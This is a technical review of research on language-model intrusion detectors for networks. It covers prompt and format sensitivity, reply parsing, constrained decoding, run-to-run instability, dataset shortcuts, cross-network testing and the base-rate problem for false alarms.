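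Rehman, Shah and colleagues credit the improvements to the flags, the fixed format and the threshold. Their runs don't separate these causes, because the model, the sample and the prompt all change between runs. An ablation that removes one element at a time and keeps the rest fixed would take little effort with 200 flows. It should include a detector that uses only the six flags and no language model. The false alarms typically came from flows where flags had fired, and the missed attacks from flows where few had, so the rules in step 2 may determine many of the detector's decisions.

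Conventional classifiers did much better than the language models. On the official test set, boosted trees reached 95% accuracy and an F1 of 0.95, a linear support vector machine (which separates the classes with a single boundary) reached 93% accuracy, and a random forest reached 87%. Only logistic regression, at 70%, scored in the language models' range. The gap is partly due to training data, because the classifiers were trained on 175,341 labelled flows that the prompted models were not given. The classifiers were also 10 to 100 times faster than the language models, which processed hundreds to a few thousand flows an hour on a modest graphics card.

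### One earlier message

A clear description of a flow can still omit the fact needed to classify it. A study of 5G control messages shows this better than any flow dataset.

The core network assigns a connected phone a temporary identity, the TMSI, and the base station assigns it a radio identifier, the RNTI, for the connection. In a blind denial-of-service attack, an attacker sends a connection request with the victim's TMSI. The network cannot verify this early message, so it accepts the request and drops the victim's session. In *From Description to Detection*, Dayaratne, Pham and colleagues (2025) gave language models a short description of the attack and asked them to find it among 1,016 messages. Twenty were attacks, 17 of which the researchers had inserted because the original recording held only three.

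Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o caught no attacks when a message arrived as bare values (`RRCSetupRequest, 123456, 98765`), but caught all of them when software added the field names, as in "RRCSetupRequest with RNTI 123456, TMSI 987654". The names add information, since even a person could not tell from the bare values which number was which.

Llama 3.1 also needed the last message that had carried the same TMSI. It labeled every message normal without that context, which gave an accuracy of 98% but an F1 of zero. When the earlier message was included, the model found all 20 attacks and raised no false alarms. Four other models of similar size also caught every attack, but they flagged between 3% and 67% of the harmless messages.

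Detection got worse when Dayaratne and colleagues showed the model a window of recent messages along with the one earlier match. F1 fell to 0.36 with two messages in the window and 0.23 with ten. They conclude that the extra messages confused the model, but part of the fall may come from a change in the task. A window counted as an attack if any message in it was one, but the software fetched an earlier match only for the newest message. If the attack was the older of two messages, the model may not have had the evidence to recognise it. Recall with two messages was 46%, close to the 50% expected if the model missed those attacks. The missing evidence wouldn't explain why false alarms rose from none to 4.5% of harmless windows, so confusion probably played a part too.

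The researchers then tested whether the wording of the attack description matters. Six models wrote 150 descriptions, which the researchers sorted by how many of the attack's essential facts each included: the type of message, the TMSI, its link to a victim, and the impersonation. F1 was higher when descriptions included more of these facts and was unrelated to their length.

| Facts stated | Descriptions | Mean F1 |
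|---|---|---|
| All four | 37 | 0.44 |
| Message type, TMSI, and the victim or the impersonation | 43 | 0.43 |
| Message type and at least one other fact | 14 | 0.14 |
| Fewer | 56 | 0.03 |

Dayaratne and colleagues overstate this result when they conclude that the monitor is sensitive to meaning and not to phrasing. Only one of the 37 complete descriptions gave perfect detection, and half scored 0.33 or less, while the description the researchers wrote by hand scored 1.0. A likely reason for the gap is that the handwritten description mentions that the attacker's request comes with a new RNTI. None of the 150 other descriptions includes this fact, so even the "complete" ones were not quite complete. Since the scores of those 37 also varied widely, phrasing probably still matters once the facts are there.

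The perfect score may not carry over to a live network. After software has fetched the earlier message, the model mostly has to notice that the TMSI matches and the RNTI doesn't. But a phone that disconnects and later returns may also present its old TMSI and get a new RNTI. With 996 harmless messages, the test could not show how often the model would mistake such a phone for an attacker.

### When rewording changes little

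*Large Language Models for Detecting Cyberattacks on Smart Grid Protective Relays* (Saber, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) reports much steadier behaviour from small models fine-tuned to tell real transformer faults from forged measurements in electrical substations. The software scaled each case's 192 current readings to between 0 and 1 and wrote them with the same number of digits so that they split into tokens consistently. The researchers then tried three other prompts: one with shorter phrasing, one with the measurements in a different order, and one without the labels that say which wire each series came from.

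Accuracy stayed above 99% for all three models on every prompt. The share of attacks they caught moved more:

| Model | Original prompt | Shorter phrasing | New order | No labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 97.6% | 95.5% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| DistilBERT with LoRA | 92.3% | 89.9% | 92.6% | 88.0% |
| GPT-2 | 97.1% | 96.0% | 95.8% | 95.8% |

LoRA works like QLoRA but without the compression. The share of attacks DistilBERT missed rose from 2.4% to 5.4%, while its accuracy fell only from 99.84% to 99.63%. The figures imply that attacks made up only about 7% of the test, so missing more of them had little effect on accuracy. Saber and colleagues also do not say whether they fine-tuned the models afresh for each prompt. If they did, the results show that a model can learn any of the four formats, but not that a running monitor would keep working if an operator changed the format.

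Prompted models can be steady as well. Swileh, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Intelligent Detection and Mitigation of Carpet-Bombing DDoS Attacks in SDN*, wrote the same 20,000 test records as JSON and as sentences. The attack spreads a flood over many targets so that no single one looks overwhelmed. For each record, software fetched the three most similar harmless examples and the three most similar attack examples and put them in the prompt. These are the approximate error counts, worked out from the reported accuracies:

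| Model | Errors with JSON | Errors with sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 13 | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 24 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34 | 74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90 | 218 |
| GPT-4o mini | 132 | 288 |

Every score is above 98%, but the change of format doubled the errors of three models and helped another. Swileh and colleagues attribute the advantage of JSON to its more regular structure. The format also affected which examples the software fetched. In one prompt they print, the target had received 4,386 packets. The harmless examples in the sentence version had 4,360, 4,384 and 4,378 packets, while those in the JSON version had 4,932, 7,090 and 3,837. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the format's effect on the model from its effect on the search.

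Both studies with stable results gave the model labelled examples in the same format as the test, through fine-tuning in the substation study and retrieval in the flood study. The classes in the flood study were also far apart. In its printed prompts, attack records show more than 20,000 packets a second and harmless ones show under 800. The brittle monitors had neither advantage. They worked from a description or a few instructions, and one missing fact could take them from perfect to useless. No experiment here varies these conditions one at a time, so this explanation could be wrong. It suggests that when a monitor's verdicts change, the first things to check are the facts the new format dropped and the flows near the boundary between classes.

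Prompt format also matters outside network security. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that earlier studies found swings of up to 76 percentage points from spacing and punctuation alone, and that more capable models are less sensitive but still affected. No format is always best. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tested a filter meant to stop coding agents from leaking data, and reports that it was 6.1 points more accurate when its policy was written in prose than in JSON, although JSON produced fewer false positives (1.3% against 3.0%). That test changed the format of the instructions, while Swileh and colleagues changed the format of the data, so prose instructions followed by structured data would be a reasonable starting point. None of these tests covers the strongest models available in December 2026.

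### Reading the reply

Even when the model's answer about a flow is correct, software still has to parse it. Zhang and colleagues used a keyword search that accepts "yes" only when "no" is absent, and vice versa. Otherwise, the software queries the model again.

They do not say whether the software looks for whole words or for any matching string of letters. Matching any string is easier to program, but it would wrongly find a "no" in the reply "Yes, this is abnormal", because "abnormal" contains those letters, as do "anomaly", "unknown" and "not". Matching whole words fixes these cases but would still find the "no" in "Yes, the server sent no reply".

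Parsing fails more often on "yes" answers than on "no" answers. An explanation of why traffic is malicious tends to contain words like "abnormal", which includes the letters "no", whereas "No, this looks normal" is parsed correctly. Retrying until the software gets a usable answer therefore biases the verdict towards "no". Suppose the model answers "yes" 80% of the time for a certain flow, half of those replies are unusable because they contain a stray "no", and every "no" reply is readable. Each attempt yields a usable "yes" with probability 0.4 and a usable "no" with probability 0.2, so the final verdict is "yes" in 0.4 / 0.6 of cases, or 67%. The software misses some attacks that the model had recognised, and nothing in the log looks like an error.

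If the model's randomness is switched off, retrying the same prompt may produce the same unreadable reply every time. A retry loop therefore needs a limit and a rule for what happens when it is reached. Passing the flow to another detector or a person is safer than recording it as benign. Telling the model what was wrong also helps. The agent in *Holmes* (2026), which investigates denial-of-service attacks on cloud networks, sends back the specific fault, such as a missing field, and asks for a corrected reply.

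Unreadable replies are common enough to distort test results. When Dayaratne and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to their prompt, about 30 windows at one setting ended with no verdict because the model asked for more information or gave inconsistent output. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) put the same general-knowledge and arithmetic questions to four models in five prompt formats. Accuracy varied by 2 points across formats for Qwen2.5 72B and by 76 points for Phi-4. Most of Phi-4's loss came from how its replies were formatted. When the prompt asked for JSON, 85% of its replies opened with the marks used to set off a block of code. The scoring software could read only 2.8% of the replies and counted the rest as wrong. Stripping the marks with a few lines of code might have recovered many of them.

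### What constrained output repairs

Constrained output removes this class of failure at the source. A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The constraint sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero and scales up the others:

P′(token) = P(token) / Z, for allowed tokens

where Z is the total probability that the model had given to the allowed tokens. Suppose it gives 0.50 to "attack", 0.30 to "benign" and 0.20 to openings such as "Based on". If only the two verdicts are allowed, Z is 0.80 and their probabilities become 0.625 and 0.375. Every reply is now readable. The balance between the verdicts is still five to three, so if the flow is harmless, the model is as wrong as before. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this failure "wrong answer, valid schema" (a schema being the definition of the permitted form).

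Researchers disagree about whether the constraint also harms the answer itself. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove that it cannot lower the chance of a correct answer if the prompt, expected format and any preceding reasoning stay the same and the constraint permits the correct answer. This is because Z in the formula is never more than 1, so dividing by it never makes an allowed token less likely. In their tests on eleven open models, constrained output matched or beat free output under these conditions. They attribute most of the losses reported in earlier work to differences between the prompts.

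*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite for three models. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 1.2 points with Qwen3 8B, 4.4 with gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 with Llama 3.1 8B. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) reports that under constraint one weak model rose from 0% to 75% and a strong one, Hermes 4 405B, fell from 92.5% to 35% on the first attempt. The losses may occur because a constraint from the first token leaves a model no room to reason before it answers, which breaks a condition of the proof. Llama 3.1 8B is a popular choice for intrusion monitors, and a possible loss of 25 points is reason enough to measure accuracy on the actual task with and without the constraint.

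The form should be small. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested the structured-output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and a form with 369 fields produced no valid results. A monitor needs only a label and perhaps a probability. Every field name and bracket also adds tokens the model must generate, and *Jev-IDS* (2026) points out that this takes time a busy detector doesn't have.

The prompt should also allow an answer such as "Unknown". If the only permitted answers are "attack" and "benign", the model has to pick one even when the record is incomplete. When most of the traffic is TCP, the instructions in *Holmes* permit three TCP-based attacks or "Unknown", which rules out impossible answers without forcing a guess.

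### The same flow on a second run

A monitor can also give different answers to the same input. Engineers usually try to prevent this by setting the model's temperature to zero, which reduces the randomness in how it picks tokens. Rehman, Shah and colleagues and Dayaratne and colleagues both did so. This makes the answers more consistent but does not guarantee that they will be identical, and *M-GATE* (2026) notes that some reasoning models do not accept the setting.

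The best measurements come from a different task, where a model judges which of two answers to a question is better. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that setting the temperature to zero cut the rate of flipped verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four models ten times on identical inputs, with the model version fixed and the temperature at zero. On one set of comparisons, the flip rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ayyagari suspects the cause is how cloud servers batch requests, which changes the order of additions and therefore the rounding, but did not test this.

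Rounding differences matter only when the model is unsure. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes measurements of token probabilities across several graphics cards. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and substantial for those between 0.2 and 0.8. In a network monitor, the unstable results would therefore be those for borderline flows.

An average can hide all of this. Ayyagari's main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked the leading models in the same order across ten runs, even though about 5% of its individual verdicts changed. That inconsistency is acceptable when comparing models, but not when a network could block a customer's phone on one run and not on the next.

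### Counting changed verdicts

The usual robustness check compares the accuracy of two formats, and it can miss nearly everything. Imagine that a monitor makes 50 errors on 1,000 flows with JSON and 50 with sentences. Its accuracy is 95% both times. If k flows are wrong in both formats, the number of flows whose verdict changes is

50 + 50 − 2k

since a flow that is wrong both times has the same verdict both times. When all the errors coincide, nothing changes. When none do, 100 verdicts change, a tenth of the traffic, and the accuracy figures are still identical. Large disagreement of this kind is plausible. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, tested four models on general language tasks and found that a given phrasing was rarely best or worst for every example. The interaction between phrasing and example accounted for 54% of the variability in individual results.

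A direct test is not expensive:

1. Collect 1,000 recent flows from the network that the monitor will watch, and add known attacks if there are any.
2. Write each flow in at least three equivalent ways, changing the format, the field order and the units one at a time. Software should be able to recover the same record from every version. If it can't, the versions differ in content. Any examples in the prompt should stay the same apart from their format.
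3. Run every version five times with a fixed model version. Five is the minimum that Ayyagari recommends for judges.
4. Count the verdicts that change between runs of the same text. This is the monitor's own noise.
5. Take the majority verdict for each version and count the changes between versions. Keep attacks that became benign apart from benign flows that became attacks.
6. Report unreadable replies and retries separately, so that a parsing fault doesn't pass for a change of mind.

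That comes to 15,000 requests, or about 100 minutes at the 0.4 seconds per flow that SERA-IDS needed with its faster models.

Counting changes requires no labels, so an operator can do it on live traffic. But it doesn't measure whether the verdicts are right. The models in *From Flows to Words* that gave every flow the same answer would score perfectly. Even if no verdict changes in 1,000 flows, the true rate of change could be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 flows in every million.

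The operator needs to repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model, and may not get to choose when that change happens. During Ayyagari's study, the cloud platform retired an older Gemini version before the planned comparison could take place.

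## Testing accuracy against simpler detectors and on unfamiliar networks

A monitor that gives consistent results can still be wrong, and checking its accuracy requires labelled traffic. Most researchers test on a randomly held-out part of a public dataset. Scores above 95% are common, both for language models and for much simpler detectors. But a detector that scores this well can lose most of its accuracy on another network, and much of it on the same network a few weeks later.

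### Learning which computer sent the packet

To build a dataset, a laboratory typically runs attack tools on a few machines, generates harmless traffic on others, and records everything. A random split puts flows from the same machines, the same software and often the same attack in both the training and the test data. After a flood of 100,000 near-identical flows, for example, almost every test flow from it closely matches one in the training data. A detector can therefore score well just by recognising patterns specific to that laboratory's traffic.

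The time-to-live value (TTL), which limits how far a packet can travel, shows how this happens. The sender's operating system sets it to a fixed number, commonly 64 on Linux and 128 on Windows, and each router subtracts one. Suppose the attack machines run Linux and sit two routers from the recording point, while the harmless machines run Windows and sit one router away. Attack packets arrive with a TTL of 62 and harmless ones with 127, so checking whether the TTL is below 100 separates them perfectly. But the TTL here reflects only the operating system and the number of routers, so on a mobile network, where most phones also start at 64, the same check would flag nearly every customer as an attacker.

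Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, point out that different machines produced the attacks and the harmless traffic in UNSW-NB15, so a detector can separate the two by identifying the machine. *From Flows to Words* also used UNSW-NB15, and one of its six warning flags fires on odd TTL values, which can help identify the machine. The problem remains in the rule library that Islam and Dina published in October 2026, which includes the minimum and maximum TTL among its 14 numerical features. They drew the flows for building and testing the library at random from the same datasets, so some of its large benefit may come from rules that identify machines.

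A near-perfect score from a simple detector is also a warning that the dataset may be too easy for comparing good detectors. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani trained XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, on flows from a 5G test network. It made 65 errors on 243,174 test flows and took about half a microsecond per flow. On the 300 flows they gave Mistral 7B, a model from 2023, XGBoost was again nearly perfect, while Mistral was right on 65% at best. That is good evidence against prompting a small, old model to do this job. But XGBoost left so few errors that a better detector could hardly improve on it, and these results don't show how either model would do on other networks.

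### Three tests of the same two models

Atif and Ali's September 2026 study runs three tests on two detectors. One is XGBoost, and the other is RoBERTa, a 2019 encoder model that they fine-tuned with LoRA. The data comes from two laboratory datasets, UNSW-NB15 from Canberra and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 from Canada, which are available with the same flow measurements. Atif and Ali drew 50,000 attack flows and 50,000 harmless flows from each.

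| Test | XGBoost F1 | RoBERTa F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Train and test on Canberra | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| Train and test on Canada | 0.978 | 0.975 |
| Train on Canberra, test on Canada | 0.812 | 0.658 |
| Train on Canada, test on Canberra | 0.073 | 0.060 |
| Canberra, attacks altered slightly (strength 0.2) | 0.619 | 0.968 |
| Canberra, attacks altered more (strength 0.5) | 0.772 | 0.945 |

On a single network, XGBoost and the language model are almost equally accurate, but XGBoost processes about 5,800 times as many flows per second. Atif and Ali cite a similar result from Mehavilla and colleagues (2026), who found an F1 of about 0.97 for XGBoost and 0.96 for the best of three small generative models.

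When Atif and Ali trained the detectors in Canberra and tested them on the Canadian data, XGBoost led by 15 points of F1. The real gap is wider than that. Both detectors caught 87% of the attacks, but XGBoost flagged 27% of the harmless flows and RoBERTa flagged 78%, or 38,780 out of 50,000. Balanced accuracy shows the difference better:

balanced accuracy = (share of attacks caught + share of harmless flows passed) / 2

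Averaging the share of attacks caught and the share of benign flows correctly passed gives XGBoost (0.87 + 0.73) / 2, or 0.80, and RoBERTa (0.87 + 0.22) / 2, or 0.55. A coin toss would score 0.50. Flagging every flow would have given an F1 of 0.667, slightly above RoBERTa's 0.658, so that F1 is not evidence of a working detector. XGBoost did better, but its 27% false-positive rate would also make it unusable in service, and the detector it beat had practically stopped working.

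In the opposite direction, with training on the Canadian data and testing on the Canberra data, both detectors caught fewer than 4% of attacks. Atif and Ali suggest that a detector trained on the Canadian attacks, mostly floods and password guessing, learns to expect high volume, which does not help it catch the quieter probes and exploits in the Canberra data. They recorded only "attack" or "harmless" for each flow, so they could not check this. They also cite a 2024 study by Cantone and colleagues that found the same collapse in performance with four classifiers and four datasets.

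#### Removing the suspicious measurements

One remedy is to delete the measurements that identify the laboratory. To find them, Atif and Ali gave a one-question decision tree each measurement separately and marked any that reached an F1 above 0.90. They then removed the marked measurements in stages and retrained XGBoost on the Canberra data.

| Removed | Measurements left | F1, same network | F1, Canadian network | Attacks missed there |
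|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTL | 36 | 0.997 | 0.049 | 97% |
| TTL and packet lengths | 32 | 0.997 | 0.028 | 99% |
| TTL, packet lengths, server TCP flags and TCP window sizes | 29 | 0.997 | 0.812 | 13% |

The score on the home network barely changes between versions, so it can't be used to predict which one will work elsewhere. Deleting TTL alone was far from enough to make the detector work elsewhere. Deleting the packet lengths as well made performance slightly worse, perhaps because they also carry information about attacks that holds on any network. Atif and Ali conclude that many measurements carry information that identifies the laboratory. This fits the results, though they did not trace what the model used.

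The table also shows a weakness in the comparison between the two detectors. Atif and Ali chose the final set of 29 measurements because XGBoost did well with it on the Canadian network, then used that set to compare XGBoost with RoBERTa on the same network. This probably favours XGBoost. With either of the other two sets, XGBoost would have missed nearly every attack, and an operator with no labelled traffic from the new network could not have known which set to pick.

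#### Disguising the attacks

For the altered-traffic test, Atif and Ali moved each attack flow towards the average harmless flow:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εμ

Here x is the attack's measurements, μ is the average over harmless flows and ε is the strength of the disguise, from 0 (unchanged) to 1 (equal to the average). They altered 23 of the 29 measurements, kept the protocol and similar fields fixed, and rounded packet and byte counts to whole numbers. They left harmless flows unchanged, so the false positive rates stayed at 0.6% for XGBoost and 0.8% for RoBERTa.

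RoBERTa's F1 never fell below 0.888 at strengths up to 0.7. XGBoost's dropped to 0.619 at 0.2, recovered to 0.820 at 0.4 and fell again. At the middle strength of 0.5, RoBERTa led by 17 points. Atif and Ali attribute XGBoost's drops to the fixed thresholds that trees apply to each measurement, since a small shift can move many flows across a threshold at once. The test rightly included harmless traffic, without which a detector that flagged everything would have looked perfectly robust.

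I would not choose a language model on the strength of this result, however.

At full strength, every disguised attack has the average harmless value in all 23 altered measurements, and RoBERTa still labelled them all as attacks. Atif and Ali leave this setting out of their comparison because it amounts to one decision counted 15,000 times. An average over many flows rarely resembles any one of them, so RoBERTa may have been detecting unnatural combinations of values, or long decimals in the text, instead of signs of an attack. An attacker who sends real packets might not leave such traces. Atif and Ali also altered the records rather than live traffic, and RoBERTa's figures come from a single training run.

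### Five months of alarms from working firewalls

*A Systematic Comparison of Large Language Models Performance for Intrusion Detection* (Bui, Boffa and colleagues, 2024) tested models on real events instead of laboratory traffic. The team, mostly from Huawei, used 2.06 million events that firewalls at the company and its customers recorded between May and October 2023. Each model sorted events into five classes, including successful attacks, failed attempts and false alarms. The score is weighted accuracy, the share of correct answers in each class averaged over the five, so random guessing would get 20%.

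They fine-tuned BERT, an encoder from 2018, and compared it with the best of more than 50 combinations of conventional models and settings. They split the data randomly and also by date, training on events up to a cutoff and testing on everything after it. The cutoff date matters because a burst of false alarms arrived between 15 and 19 August.

| Input | Model | Random split | Trained to 15 August | Trained to 21 August |
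|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packet contents, addresses and ports | Conventional | 87.8% | 68.1% | 88.1% |
| | BERT | 88.2% | 72.8% | 91.7% |
| The same, plus the firewall's name for the event | Conventional | 93.8% | 74.4% | 93.9% |
| | BERT | 97.8% | 79.1% | 98.2% |

The best-known result is BERT's fall from 98% to 79%, but in that test BERT was given the firewall's own name for each event. Without those names, it started at 88% and fell to 73%. Six more days of training data seem to reverse the whole drop, but part of the recovery may come from an easier test, because the later test also leaves out the burst. If the extra data did account for the full recovery, that would be a strong argument for frequent retraining.

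Firewall rules had detected every event in the collection, including the unfamiliar ones that Bui and colleagues call zero-day attacks, meaning attacks nobody has seen before. The study therefore measures how well a model sorts alarms, including kinds missing from its training data. It gives no evidence about attacks that the firewall missed.

BERT beat the conventional models by about five points on average, but XGBoost matched or beat RoBERTa on unaltered flow records. This is probably because packet contents are largely text, which suits a language model, while flow records are tables of numbers. A fine-tuned Mistral 7B did no better than BERT, which has a sixtieth as many parameters.

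Prompted models did far worse. On 100 events, 20 from each class, GPT-4 (2023) scored 45%, Mistral 7B 33%, and Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 between 27% and 29%. GPT-4 labelled 50 of the events as successful attacks. Giving the models the firewall's label for each event made their answers worse, because they became more likely to accept its false alarms. On the full random-split test, copying the label of the most similar past event scored 82%.

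### What tests of 2026 models show

GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer models might do much better. No published test appears to give a current frontier model ordinary flow records from a 5G network. The closest is *ShieldNet* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026; revised in December). It hid malicious code in add-on tools for AI agents, ran the tools, and tested detectors on the resulting network traffic, with web requests decrypted.

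| Detector | Harmless tools flagged | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.4% | 0.886 | 0.762 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.5% | 0.897 | 0.780 |
| Safe-NID, a conventional trained detector | 100% | 0.974 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, not fine-tuned | 94.2% | 0.884 | 0.445 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, fine-tuned | 2.2% | 0.998 | 0.987 |

Both frontier models wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the harmless tools and, judging by their balanced accuracy, also missed nearly a fifth of the malicious ones. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, flagged 34.4% of the harmless tools, so newer models have improved on it only modestly. A tool counts as flagged if any of its runs is flagged, which raises every model's false positive rate. When each run is judged separately, the fine-tuned model still raised less than a fifteenth as many false alarms as the frontier models.

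Safe-NID gets a higher F1 than either frontier model by flagging everything, because about 95% of the cases were malicious. The overall scores also don't show that, when the task was to name the attack, GPT-6 Astra scored zero on 12 of 26 types and Claude Opus 5 on nine, although the two models may have flagged some of these attacks as malicious under another name.

The small model's advantage comes from training on 6,019 examples from the same test setup. Yuan and colleagues kept the training and test servers separate and held back three attack types from training. The model still scored between 0.95 and 0.98 on those attacks. This is better evidence than a random split provides, but it doesn't cover traffic that someone else recorded on another network, where RoBERTa failed.

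#### Investigating logs

Language models also tended to suspect harmless activity in tests on computer logs. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, tested five models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on logs from 51 attack and harmless scenarios. Several models were good at spotting stolen data leaving a machine. On the other tasks they often reported harmless activity as attacks, apparently because of unusual names or high volumes. Smaller models matched or outperformed larger ones on several tasks.

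How much guidance a model gets seems to matter a great deal. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) asked models 31 specific questions about two recorded intrusions and let them search the logs. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.9%, GPT-5.6 Terra 92.1% and Claude Fable 5 88.4%. The dataset has been public since 2017, so the researchers also asked the questions without giving the models the logs. Opus 4.8 scored 50.0%, which suggests that it had seen some of the answers in training. Terra scored 18.4% and Fable 5 14.6%, so their high scores with the logs are more convincing evidence of real investigation.

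Models did much worse at open-ended searching. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) gave five models databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and asked them to find the malicious events without hints. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, correctly flagging an average of 3.8% of those events. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models* gives 46% for the same model. The two figures probably measure different things, but both sources report that no model passed. Kumar heads Simbian, which claims 95% accuracy for its own security system, according to SecurityBrief, and benefits when unaided models score badly. The result is still relevant because a monitor's work is closer to this open-ended search than to answering a prepared question.

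#### A simple rule that beats the agents

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) studied a task between these extremes. Agents running on GPT-4.1 received one alert at a time, searched the surrounding logs, and either dismissed the alert or passed it to an analyst. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from attacks.

Agents built on five common designs all missed at least 40.4% of the attacks. They often treated an empty search result as proof that the activity was harmless and dismissed the alert. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. In one design, the review spoiled 79 correct decisions and fixed 16 errors. Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides. It missed only 3.1% of the attacks and reached an F1 of 0.958. They designed it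 after studying the failures on these same alerts, so a test on new alerts would be more persuasive.

The comparison also lacks a simple baseline, though the paper's breakdown of the alerts is enough to construct one. Two detection rules, both triggered by failed web requests, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A line of code that escalated alerts from those two rules and dismissed all others would catch 97.8% of the attacks with no false alarms, for an F1 of 0.989, which is higher than that of any agent in the study. But it would be useless on a network where ordinary customers mistype web addresses, for the same reason that the TTL rule is.

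### A test plan

An operator can avoid most of these problems with a test that takes a few weeks, most of it spent on labelling.

1. **Start with simple baselines.** Score a detector that flags everything, a one-question rule for each measurement, and boosted trees trained on the same labels as the language model. If a one-question rule does nearly as well as the monitor, look for a quirk of the data before testing anything else.
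2. **Fix the whole system before the final test.** That includes the measurements, prompt, threshold, model version and the way the model is hosted. When Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani ran Mistral 7B through an online service instead of on their own machine, the number of harmless flows it flagged rose from 29 to 117 out of 118. Choosing measurements by their results on another network requires a third network for the final score.
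3. **Test on a later period.** Train on the past, test on the following weeks, and repeat with several cut-off dates, because one date can fall just before or just after an unusual event.
4. **Test on a different network.** Another region, a different supplier's equipment or a partner's network will do. Test in both directions if possible, since success in one says little about the other.
5. **Keep a realistic attack rate.** Use ordinary traffic in its natural proportions and add a small number of known attacks. Report the false positive rate and the number of alerts a day beside F1, since the tests above contained anything from 18% to 95% attacks and real traffic contains far fewer.
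6. **Report each attack type separately, with the number of cases.** Tsegai and colleagues had only two alerts from an attacker gaining extra privileges, too few for any conclusion. Even catching 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 86%.

The evaluation should then compare the language model with the boosted trees at the same false positive rate, on data from the later period and from the other network. If the model detects attack types in that data that the trees miss, it is worth running alongside them. If it only matches the total number of attacks they detect, the trees are the better choice because they run thousands of times faster.

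## False alarms, confidence scores and when the model should abstain

How many of a detector's alerts are real depends on both its error rates and the base rate, which is the share of all traffic that is malicious. The base rate is far lower on a working network than in the usual test sets.

### One real alert in a thousand

Suppose a network carries 10 million flows a day, 100 of them malicious. Its monitor catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless flows, which is better than many of the monitors described so far. Each day the monitor raises 100 × 0.95 = 95 true alerts and 9,999,900 × 0.01 = 99,999 false ones. Its precision is 95 / 100,094, or about 0.1%.

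In general, with base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f:

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Since b here is 1 in 100,000, precision stays low unless f is tiny too.

| False positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 499,995 | 0.02% |
| 1% | 99,999 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 49% |

False alerts have to fall to 95 a day for an alert to have even odds of being real, which requires a false positive rate of 95 / 9,999,900, or about 1 in 105,000. Catching more attacks would barely improve those odds, because perfect recall would add only five true alerts a day.

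Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about a small computer installation that logged a million records a day. With two intrusions a day, each touching ten records, the base rate was 2 intrusion records in every 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson assumed these inputs rather than measuring them, but the result holds for any base rate this low. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), cites research on power stations and factories suggesting that most operators lose faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

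A claim of "95% accuracy" usually comes from a test with a far higher base rate. If half the test flows are attacks and the monitor correctly classifies 95% of both attacks and benign flows, 95% of its alerts in the test are real. On the network above, the same monitor would raise half a million false alerts a day, and about one alert in 5,300 would be real.

Small tests also can't show that a false positive rate is low enough. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) describes a triage test on 50 real and 50 false alerts, in which GPT-5 came close to a perfect score. To support a claimed false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a monitor would have to process roughly 300,000 harmless flows without a false alarm.

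If a monitor acts on every alert, each false alert blocks legitimate traffic. If the 10 million flows came from 10,000 phones and the errors were spread evenly among them, each phone would lose service ten times a day.

Putting a filter in front of the language model raises the base rate, which is the share of the model's alerts that come from real attacks. With the filter above, the model would receive about 100,000 alerts a day, 95 of them real. Judging by its published scores, the multi-agent system built by Tsegai and colleagues wrongly escalated about 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts. At the error rates those scores imply, it would escalate 92 of the 95 attacks along with nearly 1,200 false alarms, for a precision of 7%. Its precision in their test was about 95% because 18% of the test alerts came from attacks.

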